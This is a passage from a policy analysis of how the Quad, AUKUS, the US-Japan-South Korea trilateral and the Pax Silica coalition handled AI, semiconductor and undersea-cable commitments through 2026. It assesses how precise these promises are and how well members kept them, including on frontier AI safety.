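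In AI research, then, the Quad was three bilateral relationships with the United States. On these figures, if the United States had left, the other three would have had little joint AI work to continue, although being able to carry on without one member is supposed to be an advantage of four-member groups. The data end in 2020, before the Quad had any technology programme, so research ties may have grown since, though six awards of about $1 million each will not have changed them much.

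### Chips and cables

The Quad has made the least progress on chips. In September 2021 the leaders promised to map semiconductor capacity and identify vulnerabilities in supply. By September 2024 they had a memorandum on a "contingency network" for chip supply chains. One participant in the Sydney dialogue thought the Quad should reassess whether the memorandum was still fit for purpose, now that demand had surged and factories could not keep up. In Atlanta on 31 October 2026, the foreign ministers announced an effort to identify chokepoints in semiconductor and AI supply chains before they cause disruption, which is close to what the leaders had promised five years earlier.

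The Quad has good reasons to redraw the map. The AI boom has made some parts scarce that mattered less in 2021, including high-speed memory. A map of chokepoints could also help governments deny supplies to others as well as protect their own. Participants in Sydney had suggested a similar inventory of economic tools and chokepoints that the Quad could use in a crisis. The ministers announced only a plan to protect their own supplies, and the Manila press release seventeen days later does not mention it. By then, all four countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) reported. Pax Silica covers many of the same issues and has more members.

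The Quad has done better on undersea cables, which carry almost all international data. Australia set up a Cable Connectivity and Resilience Centre to give governments technical assistance, particularly in Southeast Asia. Australia, Japan and the United States also funded the East Micronesia Cable, which cost 135 million Australian dollars. According to the 2024 commentary, however, the cable is not officially a Quad project, and India did not contribute. In Delhi the ministers reported "tangible support" for connecting every member of the Pacific Islands Forum by cable by 2026. They did not say which cables this support had paid for, so it is unclear how much the Quad added to what its members would have financed anyway. In Manila the leaders welcomed an extension of Australia's work to electricity cables.

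The Quad has so far delivered mainly where one government could act through its own agency and budget. Australia runs the cable centre, and the US State Department signed the grant for Palau. The Quad label adds some coordination and diplomatic weight to these projects, and probably some money. Mapping the chip supply chain requires sensitive information from companies in all four countries, and that effort has produced only a memorandum and a second announcement.

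### Twenty-six months without a summit

Between March 2021 and September 2024 the Quad's leaders held six summits, two of them by video. After the Wilmington summit of 21 September 2024 they did not meet again for almost 26 months. In July 2025 the foreign ministers committed the group to a summit that India would host later that year, but it did not take place. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that none of the four delegations would give a date for a summit at the Delhi meeting in May 2026. Donald Trump had declined to travel to India without a trade deal, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026).

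The foreign ministers kept meeting, twice in Washington in 2025 and then in Delhi in May 2026, Manila in July and Atlanta in October. The meetings were short. The one in Atlanta lasted about 40 minutes, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026), so officials had presumably settled the long joint text beforehand.

Those officials never stopped working together. Participants in the Sydney dialogue complained that the Quad gets little credit for working groups that cooperate every month. During the gap the four governments coordinated relief after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, put coast guard officers aboard one another's ships, and practised moving disaster supplies. Technology was a smaller part of this work. Apart from the ministers' general statements, the key Quad documents that India's foreign ministry lists for 2025 have titles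 about pandemics, earthquake relief, logistics, disaster response and counterterrorism, but not technology. Governments and industry did hold a forum on undersea cables in New Delhi that July.

Projects with a budget and an agency in charge, such as the one in Palau, continued without leaders' meetings. New commitments on AI were slower to appear. The Quad announced its first programme for spreading AI across the region at a ministers' meeting in Atlanta, the third such meeting in about five months. This pattern is consistent with the Sydney participants' view that leaders' meetings matter partly because they motivate bureaucracies at home, but it doesn't prove it.

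### What the four wrote about AI in 2026

The Delhi statement of 26 May treats AI as an economic matter. The ministers called it "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity", which depends on reliable supply chains, and welcomed Pax Silica. They wanted a deeper partnership across the whole range of technology, from minerals and factories to compute and semiconductors, and treated compute as something for the four countries to build and secure. For follow-up, they announced work on communications standards, chiefly for 6G, a workshop on digital identity, and talks on training people for standards work, none of which concerns AI models.

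The ministers came closest to a safety concern in a paragraph on terrorism, where they promised to help partners respond to the use of "emerging technologies for terrorist purposes". India had hosted a workshop on that subject in September 2025. That phrase would cover a terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon, but the ministers did not mention AI there or propose any test or rule for developers.

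The Atlanta press release is more specific about AI. The ministers said they intended to put over $85 million in funding and technical help towards access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a Quad "SI Accelerator". As Jha reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (2026), they did not specify each country's contribution or how they would distribute the assistance. EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) reports that they also gave no source of funds, list of projects or delivery schedule.

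The ministers described the $85 million as an intention, but others described it more firmly. Nippon.com's headline was *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) reported that Trump cited a funding commitment of that size at the Manila summit. The press release that the leaders issued there contains no figure. The four have also not said whether the $85 million includes existing programmes. The critical minerals framework they announced in Delhi is a reason for caution, because an Indian official told reporters that its headline figure of up to $20 billion reflected what each partner was already doing.

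In Manila on 17 November the leaders affirmed the accelerator and said its job is to coordinate and fund "access, deployment, and technical assistance" for trusted AI across the region. They made no commitments on testing models before release, on the most capable models as a class, or on compute limits. In both the Delhi and Manila texts, the words "safe" and "safety" refer only to ships and the sea. 日本時事新聞's clause-by-clause account of the Atlanta release includes AI funding, the search for chokepoints, telecoms and cybersecurity, but not safety testing, frontier models or compute limits.

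The leaders did not define "trusted." In the Quad's telecoms work, a trusted supplier is one that the four governments regard as secure, which separates American or Japanese equipment from Huawei's. If the word means the same for AI, it describes who built a model, not what the model can do, so an American model that helps a novice plan a cyberattack would still come from a trusted supplier.

Two other passages in the 2026 texts come close to AI safety concerns. The Manila leaders acknowledged a rapid rise in the number and scale of cyber incidents and announced closer cooperation on cybersecurity. They did not link the rise to AI, though models can now find and exploit software flaws at low cost. In all three texts the four also condemned "arbitrary export restrictions", a phrase aimed at China's controls on minerals. Shalal (2026) noted in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains,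 denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that they did not name China in Atlanta. The Quad thus writes about export controls mostly as a victim of other countries' controls. CSET had recommended that the four coordinate their own controls and investment screening, but the 2026 texts contain no such plan.

The accelerator could still serve a safety purpose later by attaching conditions to its funding, such as supporting only models that a government institute has tested. Developers might accept this to gain customers, and it would require no treaty or new law. However, $85 million spread over a whole region would be a small incentive for the largest developers, and nothing the leaders have published suggests that they plan such a condition.

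### The record on the five tests

The Quad's promises vary most in precision. Its telecoms promise for Palau was specific enough that anyone could check whether the network exists. The Manila leaders' promise on cybersecurity, that "we plan to work together to achieve an open and secure cyberspace", is too vague for anyone to show that a government has broken it. Most of the 2026 wording on AI is similarly vague. The stated intention to provide $85 million, for example, has no deadline.

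Observers can easily check compliance when the result is a cable or a radio mast, but spending is harder to follow. The Quad has no secretariat to keep accounts, and its members write the factsheets on their own performance. To check spending on the accelerator, observers would need to know at least each country's contribution and which projects it funded.

The four Quad countries do well at what they have chosen to do. They have aid budgets, experienced agencies and companies that can build the equipment. They are less able to set rules for companies. The Sydney participants, who were mostly sympathetic to the Quad, thought it unlikely to gain the authority for collective action on economic security. Each country would have to implement any standard or control through its own legal system, as COCOM's members did.

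The missing summit shows how little happens when the Quad breaks a promise. The July 2025 commitment to hold it was among the Quad's most precise, naming a host and a year. The summit did not take place as promised, but India kept the chair, work continued, and the other members withdrew nothing that outsiders could see. Late or thin delivery on technology has had similarly few consequences for members, apart from some embarrassment. According to *Meeting the moment*, the Quad "has struggled to deliver on many of its announcements", which participants regarded as a gift to its critics and rivals. Many participants also argued that the Quad had consistently outperformed expectations. These views can both be true because expectations were low at the start.

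China's absence from the Quad hardly matters for aid, since Palau's network will work whether or not China approves of it, but it would matter a great deal for a promise to restrain frontier AI. The four members are more entangled with China than their statements imply. Over the decade that CSET studied, American researchers wrote more AI papers with Chinese colleagues than with colleagues from the other three Quad countries combined. Australia, India and Japan each had stronger research and investment ties to China than to one another.

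## What three-country arrangements have delivered: US-Japan-India, US-Japan-South Korea and AUKUS

Three governments should find agreement easier than four, and the United States already belongs to a three-country group with each of its Quad partners. It holds talks with Japan and India, shares military technology with Australia and Britain under AUKUS, and works with Japan and South Korea, which is the main source of the fast memory that AI processors need. Some of these groups have delivered far more than others, and only AUKUS has changed what its members' firms may legally do.

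### US-Japan-India

Officials from the United States, Japan and India first met as a group on 19 December 2011, for four hours at the State Department. All sides quickly denied wanting to isolate China, according to *Inside the first ever U.S.-Japan-India trilateral meeting* (2011), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The foreign ministers first met jointly in 2015, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *U.S.-India-Japan First Trilateral Meeting* (2015), and again in September 2017. The three leaders first met together at the G20 summit in Buenos Aires in late 2018. They met again in Osaka on 28 June 2019, as the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha (2019), the upper house of parliament. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called the group "JAI", from the countries' initials, which is also Hindi for "victory". Modi said they had discussed the Indo-Pacific region, connectivity and infrastructure,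 according to The Statesman.

The leaders do not appear to have met in this format since, and the three governments have announced no standing body on AI. The Quad's leaders began meeting in 2021, and Australia's presence in that group has few drawbacks for the other three. When American and Japanese officials met in Tokyo in October 2026, they agreed to coordinate more closely with India and other partners on maritime security, critical minerals and infrastructure, according to IANS's *US, Japan seek closer Quad coordination* (2026).

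### The bilateral pacts

The United States, Japan and India do most of their AI work in pairs. In February 2025 Modi and Donald Trump launched TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which replaced a Biden-era programme. Its main promise on AI was a roadmap, due by the end of that year, for financing, powering and building large data centres in India with American technology. The two leaders also promised to protect sensitive technology. They did not mention testing models or working with safety institutes, although India had announced its own institute two weeks earlier. A dispute over tariffs damaged relations within months.

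The United States and Japan do have a clause on their AI institutes, in the Technology Prosperity Deal they signed on 28 October 2025. The deal covers AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, space, 6G and fusion. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), it will coordinate the two countries' AI exports and "refocus the partnership" between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute, so it redirects an existing relationship. It is not legally binding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*. Japan's Cabinet Office's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) names the parties as the Cabinet Office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House office has no power to regulate AI developers and does not run CAISI, which is part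 of the Commerce Department.

South Korea signed a similar deal the same week. MeriTalk's *US signs tech prosperity deals with Japan, South Korea* reported that CAISI is to work with the Korean institute on aligning global standards. CAISI now has links to both the Japanese and Korean institutes, but neither deal creates any obligations between those two. The Quad's research ties also ran mostly through the United States.

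The clearest follow-up so far is in computing. In March 2026 the White House announced a memorandum under which Argonne National Laboratory, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia will develop computing architectures together. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026), also lists work on pharmaceutical supply chains under the 2025 deal.

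India and Japan have written more about safety with each other than either has with Washington in these pacts. On 2 July 2026 Modi and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi agreed to develop a "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI ecosystem together. The agreement covers governance, infrastructure and model development, according to ANI's *India, Japan Deepen AI Cooperation for Safe, Human-Centric Ecosystem* (2026). The promise of a trustworthy ecosystem is too vague for anyone to tell whether either government has broken it. The most checkable promise is a goal of inviting 500 Indian AI professionals to Japan by 2030. The two countries' foreign and defence ministers again promised deeper cooperation on AI on 19 November, two days after the Quad summit, as reported in Hindustan Times' *India-Japan 2+2 dialogue* (2026).

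### US-Japan-South Korea after Camp David

Japan and South Korea each have a defence treaty with the United States but none with each other, and disputes over Japan's colonial rule of Korea kept them from cooperating closely for decades. On 18 August 2023 President Joe Biden hosted President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at Camp David. The leaders promised to consult quickly on shared threats and set out a long programme of joint work. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea* (2023) records these commitments, which can be compared with what followed.

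| Promise at Camp David | What followed |
|---|---|
| Share data on North Korean missile launches in real time by the end of 2023 | The system started in December 2023 |
| Hold regular joint military exercises | Two exercises by November 2024 |
| Meet every year at the level of leaders and several ministers | Leaders met in November 2024; foreign ministers meet often; other ministers lapsed in 2025 |
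| Launch early-warning pilots for supply-chain disruption | Governments exchange warnings and agreed in September 2026 to strengthen the system |
| Connect the agencies that police technology theft | A Disruptive Technology Protection Network; two memoranda of intent in April 2024 |
| Help shape international governance of AI | Talks and general statements; no announced joint evaluation |

The promise the three governments kept best was to share missile data. It had a deadline, each government could see whether the data arrived, and all three wanted protection against the same country. The AI promise was much weaker. The leaders affirmed "our respective efforts" to shape international governance, so each government only had to continue what it was already doing. The leaders did mention "frontier AI systems" as a subject for international discussion.

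Japan, South Korea and the United States came closest to a commitment on safety testing in June 2024, when their commerce and industry ministers met for the first time. In the *Joint Statement Japan-Republic of Korea-United States Commerce and Industry Ministerial Meeting* (2024), published by Japan's industry ministry (METI), the ministers agreed to "deepen discussions" on interoperable standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety, and said they intended to meet every year. That November, the three countries' leaders spoke only of "strengthening engagement on AI safety" in the *Joint Statement of Japan, the Republic of Korea, and the United States* (2024), published by Japan's foreign ministry.

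AI safety then dropped out of the trio's main texts. In September 2025 the foreign ministers committed to cooperate on AI, quantum and biotechnology and welcomed workshops on protecting the quantum industry, but did not mention AI safety (*Joint Statement from the Trilateral Meeting* (2025)). A year later they again named AI as a priority area, according to Prokerala's *US, Japan, South Korea boost tech ties* (2026), whose summary of their joint statement does not mention safety testing. The change followed the arrival of the Trump administration, which had removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. Tokyo and Seoul kept their safety institutes, but joint texts need the agreement of all three governments.

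The three countries have done more on technology protection, though mostly through contact between agencies. The heads of their export-control offices held their first in-person meeting in Tokyo in February 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Readout On The Trilateral United States-Japan-Republic Of Korea Convening* (2024), and agreed to cooperate on controls for critical technologies and to align further on Russia. The April memoranda then covered sharing information on illicit transfers and enforcing existing controls. These steps would help catch smugglers, but they do not oblige South Korea to restrict any particular chip. The coordinated limits on chip-making machines came from the US-Japan-Netherlands understanding, which South Korea did not join.

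The US-Japan-South Korea arrangement has also survived the departure of its founders. Kishida left office in October 2024 and Biden in January 2025, and South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law. Chatham House, the London think tank, counted at least 80 meetings of officials in the first two years. It also found that the foreign ministers had met three times in 2025, while the national security advisers and the ministers for defence, finance, and commerce and industry had not yet met that year. It blamed political uncertainty in South Korea and a lack of bureaucratic capacity in Washington.

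A small secretariat, created in November 2024, helps sustain the US-Japan-South Korea work. Its officials met in Washington on 24 August 2026, according to *Japan-U.S.-ROK Trilateral Coordinating Secretariat Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The Quad's working groups continued without a secretariat, so having one is probably helpful but not essential.

In 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea signed agreements on other subjects. Their foreign ministers agreed in September to carry out a July memorandum on small modular nuclear reactors. On 30 October they signed another, which creates a Trilateral Arctic Pacific Partnership, as reported in The Korea Times' *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclarization* (2026). The group can evidently still turn an idea into a signed text within about a year, but it has not chosen to do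 so for AI.

### AUKUS Pillar II: the joint AI trials

AUKUS has two pillars. Pillar I is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including undersea warfare, hypersonic weapons, quantum technologies, cyber operations, and AI and autonomy. AUKUS is the only one of the three-country arrangements in which governments have publicly exchanged working AI models and run them on one another's equipment.

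In the first trial, at a British airbase in April 2023, the three countries flew drones whose software identified military targets. A working group of 70 people retrained models while the aircraft were in flight, and the partners swapped models between their drones, according to InnovationAus' *AUKUS Pillar II*. Retraining in flight matters because a model trained to recognise one kind of vehicle may fail if an enemy changes the vehicle's appearance. Later that year, the partners tested robotic ground vehicles against jamming and other electronic attacks in South Australia.

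The trials have since become larger. During the 2025 Talisman Sabre exercise, the partners used AI on autonomous aircraft, vehicles and boats to disrupt a simulated amphibious landing in Queensland. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* reports that they have also developed algorithms to analyse signals from all three navies' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. In another demonstration, operators in Australia controlled Britain's large uncrewed submarine Excalibur while it was in British waters. Japan has joined some of the underwater communications work, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II Advanced Capabilities webinar transcript* (2026). Singsit (2026) reported in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* that a further maritime trial was under way off Southern California in October 2026.

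These trials resemble safety evaluations in one respect, since the partners must agree on a test and run it on shared models. But they measure whether a weapon or sensor works under pressure, not whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen. The models also belong to the governments or their contractors, so no commercial developer has to consent to sharing them. For military AI, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* recommends that Australia's armed forces set up an independent review of high-risk systems, with testers who deliberately try to make them fail.

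### The exemption from arms export licences

American law treats sharing military technology as an export, even when an engineer only explains a design to a foreign colleague. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and its implementing regulations, known as ITAR, the engineer's company normally needs a State Department licence first. These rules threatened to slow much of Pillar II. The United States had signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007 to ease the same problem, but companies made little use of them.

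Congress wrote a broader exemption into the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2023. The two main conditions were that Britain and Australia each have export controls comparable to America's and each give the United States a comparable exemption from its own rules. In April 2024 the administration told Congress that it could not yet certify that they had met these conditions. It certified both countries in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September 2024.

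Australia had to change its criminal law to qualify for the American exemption. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created offences for passing controlled technology to foreigners without a permit, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and lifted the permit requirement for most dealings with Britain and the United States. Britain issued a general licence for trade among the three countries. The American exemption covers only approved users in the partner countries and does not apply to a list of the most sensitive technologies, which remain under the old licensing rules.

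The exemption does little directly for frontier AI safety because it covers defence items and their technical data, and a commercial chatbot is normally neither. Safety institutes that want to share a dangerous test result face other barriers, such as classification rules and their agreements with developers.

### The 2025 review and the state of play

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a review of AUKUS to check that it fitted the Trump administration's priorities. This caused alarm in Australia, which had already begun paying towards the expansion of American submarine yards. The review took about six months, and when the three defence ministers met at the Pentagon on 10 December 2025, they presented its completion as a move to delivery, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025). The licence exemption stayed in force throughout.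 Revoking it would have required a formal change of rules or law, whereas a new administration can drop a phrase like "engagement on AI safety" by leaving it out of the next statement.

Pillar II has had less success in producing equipment that forces can use. It got its first "signature project", on underwater technology, only in 2026, nearly five years after AUKUS began. In *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs judges that the submarine programme is making more visible progress. Some of the funding is also small. In July 2026 Australia awarded $6.2 million to three companies from the 2025 maritime innovation challenge, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026).

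The assessments mostly agree that the partners have built useful ways to cooperate and must now get results from them. Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, compares what they have built to scaffolding that has not yet been shown to bear weight. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published by the Australian defence think tank ASPI on 2 December 2026, credits Pillar II with important mechanisms for cooperation and experiment but expects it to be judged on whether it delivers. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* is harsher. It contrasts Pillar II with the submarine programme, whose clear end point has driven changes to bureaucracies, regulations and budgets.

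Britain and the United States have meanwhile started a defence AI partnership without Australia. It brings together the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office, and its aims include protecting critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). This suggests that even close partners like the AUKUS members find some AI work easier to do bilaterally.

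### Why AUKUS reached binding law

AUKUS needed legislation because ministers cannot waive a licensing statute in a communiqué. Without action by Congress, much of the promised sharing would have stayed slow. After the Camp David summit, US, Japanese and South Korean officials could discuss AI safety evaluations without a new law, but they could also let those discussions lapse.

Congress could also offer or withhold easier access to American military technology, which is very valuable to British and Australian firms and unavailable to outsiders. This is close to Nordhaus's club, except that members gain a privilege rather than escape a tariff. Australia tightened its controls before it received the exemption, so the conditions worked as intended, at least on paper.

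Enforcement is also easier because the penalties fall on people and companies, so no government has to punish an ally. If an Australian engineer passes controlled designs to a foreign buyer, for example, an Australian prosecutor can bring a case. The AUKUS partners put the penalties in place before the sharing began, whereas Japan and Norway stiffened their laws only after the breach in the Toshiba affair.

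The three countries also trusted each other far more at the outset than most countries do. They have shared intelligence for decades as members of the Five Eyes, along with Canada and New Zealand, and have long vetted staff to each other's satisfaction. Japan, by contrast, began clearing people to handle sensitive economic information only in 2025. The United States probably would not offer India, which buys much of its weaponry from Russia, anything like the AUKUS exemption.

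Congress could strike a similar bargain for frontier AI by easing access to advanced chips for countries that require developers to test their models and protect the weights. But the AUKUS laws mainly let members share more with each other while keeping outsiders out, which the defence industries of all three countries wanted. A law that made American laboratories delay a profitable model would face opposition from the firms it covered, and easier trade with Australia would do little to win them over.

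### A trio without the United States

Australia, Canada and India announced a technology partnership at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. It covers green energy, critical minerals and the "development and mass adoption" of AI (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *Operationalizing the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership*). The prime ministers wanted officials to meet in the first quarter of 2026, The Wire (2025) reported. By 10 July the three had signed a memorandum between their industry and technology ministries to support information sharing and joint projects on AI, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

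The memorandum came less than eight months after the announcement, which is quick by the standards of the Quad. The closest it comes to addressing safety is a commitment to harness emerging technologies "responsibly". All three countries have set up AI safety institutes, so they could run joint tests on open-weight models without asking Washington or any developer. To test a closed model before release, they would still need an American company's consent.

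## Pax Silica and the turn to supply chains

Unlike the Quad and AUKUS, Pax Silica has added members since it was founded. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF. The initiative, led by Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, aims to make members less dependent on China for the things AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

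| Date | Who signed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| Early 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| By 1 June 2026 | Finland, Greece, Sweden and probably one other | About 14 |
| Late June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama, the European Union and others | 24 |

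Accounts of the launch disagree about who signed. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven states, and NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries sent representatives, but early in 2026 Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* still reported that the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, had not signed.

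### Why India and the EU joined

India signed the Pax Silica declaration during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a few weeks after taking part in an American ministerial meeting on critical minerals. Helberg presented the signing as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). He meant that a supplier can use its customers' reliance to put pressure on them, as China has done with minerals.

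India's other likely motive was access to AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department had always described Pax Silica as more about AI than chips. Much of the Indian press nevertheless saw it as a semiconductor group. In the launch text (copy published by the Government of Lithuania), the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the whole range of AI technology. India has no frontier developer, so even a soft promise of access is valuable to it. Some commentators also described the group as a club whose insiders could control chokepoints. If they were right, staying outside carried a risk, much as it does in Nordhaus's climate clubs.

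The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on 25 June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists its reasons as more resilient supply chains, closer coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. Earlier that month, new American restrictions had abruptly cut European and other allies off from the most advanced US models, and Euronews (2026) reported that the mood in Brussels was sour. The episode gave the EU reason to distrust Washington, but also to seek a seat in any group where Washington discusses who gets access.

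France was among the loudest sceptics and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times* that draws on Euronews. The Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. Signing therefore required very little of Europe, which probably explains much of the coalition's growth. In Barrett's model, too, treaties attract many members when little is at stake.

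### The first ten

On 15 November 2026, the first ten governments to join Pax Silica went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so these governments seem to have been invited because they joined early.

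Washington had wanted more signatures. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the Chinese news site 观察者网's summary of *Financial Times* and Euronews reports. EU member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it did not get authority to sign in time. There seems to have been no announcement since that any of the four has signed.

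Europe hesitated partly because of the substance of the US proposal. The United States wanted to turn an alliance on AI supply chains into a wider economic security pact, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported complaints about vague definitions and the risk to the EU's freedom to regulate. The inner group therefore consists largely of governments that could accept broad wording quickly.

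With 25 signatories, Pax Silica is too large to count as minilateral, but its size matters less than whether each member's choice still affects the others, as it does among Barrett's four contributors. Costa Rica could leave without any other member needing to change its plans, but the coalition would lose most of its influence over chip-making materials if Japan left, and over fast memory if South Korea did.

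Each new member helps a group diversify its suppliers and shipping routes, as Chile does with its lithium and Panama with its ports. But a joint restriction is harder to negotiate in a large group, because every added government has its own firms to protect and its own view of the wording. The San Francisco ten are a small circle of the kind Kahler found inside the large postwar institutions, but their membership is poorly suited to controlling chips. They include Qatar, which supplies capital and energy, and lack the Netherlands, which makes the most important chipmaking machines.

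### What the ten agreed to protect

According to the Times of Oman, the ten governments defined two categories of asset that they intend to protect together.

1. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to AI supply chains. They include any whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
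2. Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains, such as ports, transport, communications, energy networks and logistics platforms. The concern is that disruption, hostile control or exposure of data could seriously harm a member's economy or essential services.

The weights of a frontier model seem to fit the first category, since they are software whose theft could give a rival a military advantage. Protecting them serves the members' wish to keep technology away from competitors, and it also improves safety, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. But it does nothing about a dangerous model that its developer chooses to sell or publish.

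The signatories proposed five working groups:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation across the layers of AI technology
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last would be the natural place to discuss testing models, if members wanted to. Officials in the first are more likely to discuss which rules to avoid.

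The ten also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets from undue access, influence or control. Because each government sets its own policies, one with weak rules could enforce them fully and still leave a gap. Japan and Norway had such gaps before the Toshiba affair.

In a line that resembles an alliance treaty, the signatories of the declaration affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Unlike members of an alliance, they do not promise any particular response if one of them is attacked, coerced or robbed.

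### What the declaration leaves out

观察者网 notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies or binding system of joint export restrictions. The site is generally critical of American technology policy and has little reason to play down a pact aimed at China, so its reading is probably fair. The detailed press accounts also report no deadlines, penalties, or required tests or limits for frontier models. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes the aim as combating the "unauthorised transfer or misuse" of technology. Misuse could in principle include using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but the two categories concern assets that outsiders might steal or disrupt.

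Some EU governments wanted more objective criteria for deciding what counts as "sensitive" or "critical". They feared that Washington could otherwise use supply-chain security to press allies into new technology restrictions. A recent example was the Biden administration's 2025 plan to ration AI chips, which sorted EU countries into different tiers before Trump withdrew it. The Commission also asked for a note saying that the EU takes "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, the term its AI Act uses. The final text includes such a footnote for some participants, as does the Quad's Manila press release.

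The Elcano Royal Institute's judgement that the founding declaration added no new policies still seems right. The declaration's sentences open with phrases such as "We seek", "We support" and "We believe", which make no promise a government could be caught breaking. In its defence, allies have to agree on what they are protecting before they can protect it together, and a public signal gives officials a reason to start. Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the alliance's aim as setting "a political and material perimeter", and the political part can reasonably come first. The State Department made a similar case in November, when it announced that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

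COCOM's record supports only part of that reply. COCOM had no treaty either, but officials could check a machine against a list of technical specifications. They cannot check a shipment against a category such as technologies that might create undue economic leverage. The working groups could turn the categories into lists, which would be the clearest sign that the signalling had practical results. Eleven months after its launch, the coalition had definitions but no list.

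### The money

Much of the money for Pax Silica is still only planned. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Only Congress can appropriate the money. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that covers federal agencies, found no record of how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The full $250 million would be less than half of what the company Epsilon planned to spend on its battery plant in North Carolina.

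A second project, the "Silicon Highway", is more concrete. It would start in Panama, where software would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to flag risky cargo, and speed approved shipments through customs. The State Department gave applicants eight days to apply, from 12 to 20 August. It described a commitment of up to $50 million for the Panama pilot and possible expansion to other countries, but the public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no award, though it cautioned that its search did not rule one out.

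| | Pax Silica Fund | Silicon Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $250 million | Up to $50 million |
| Stage reached | Stated intention | Applications closed |
| Appropriation or award found | None | None |

A verification system for cargo would be useful beyond Panama, because resale through third countries was COCOM's weakest point. It would also raise questions about who sees companies' shipping data and how a wrongly flagged firm could appeal. In its explanatory statement for 2027, which is not enacted law, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

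Local opposition is another obstacle. While the ten governments were signing in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026).

### The AI Opportunity Statement

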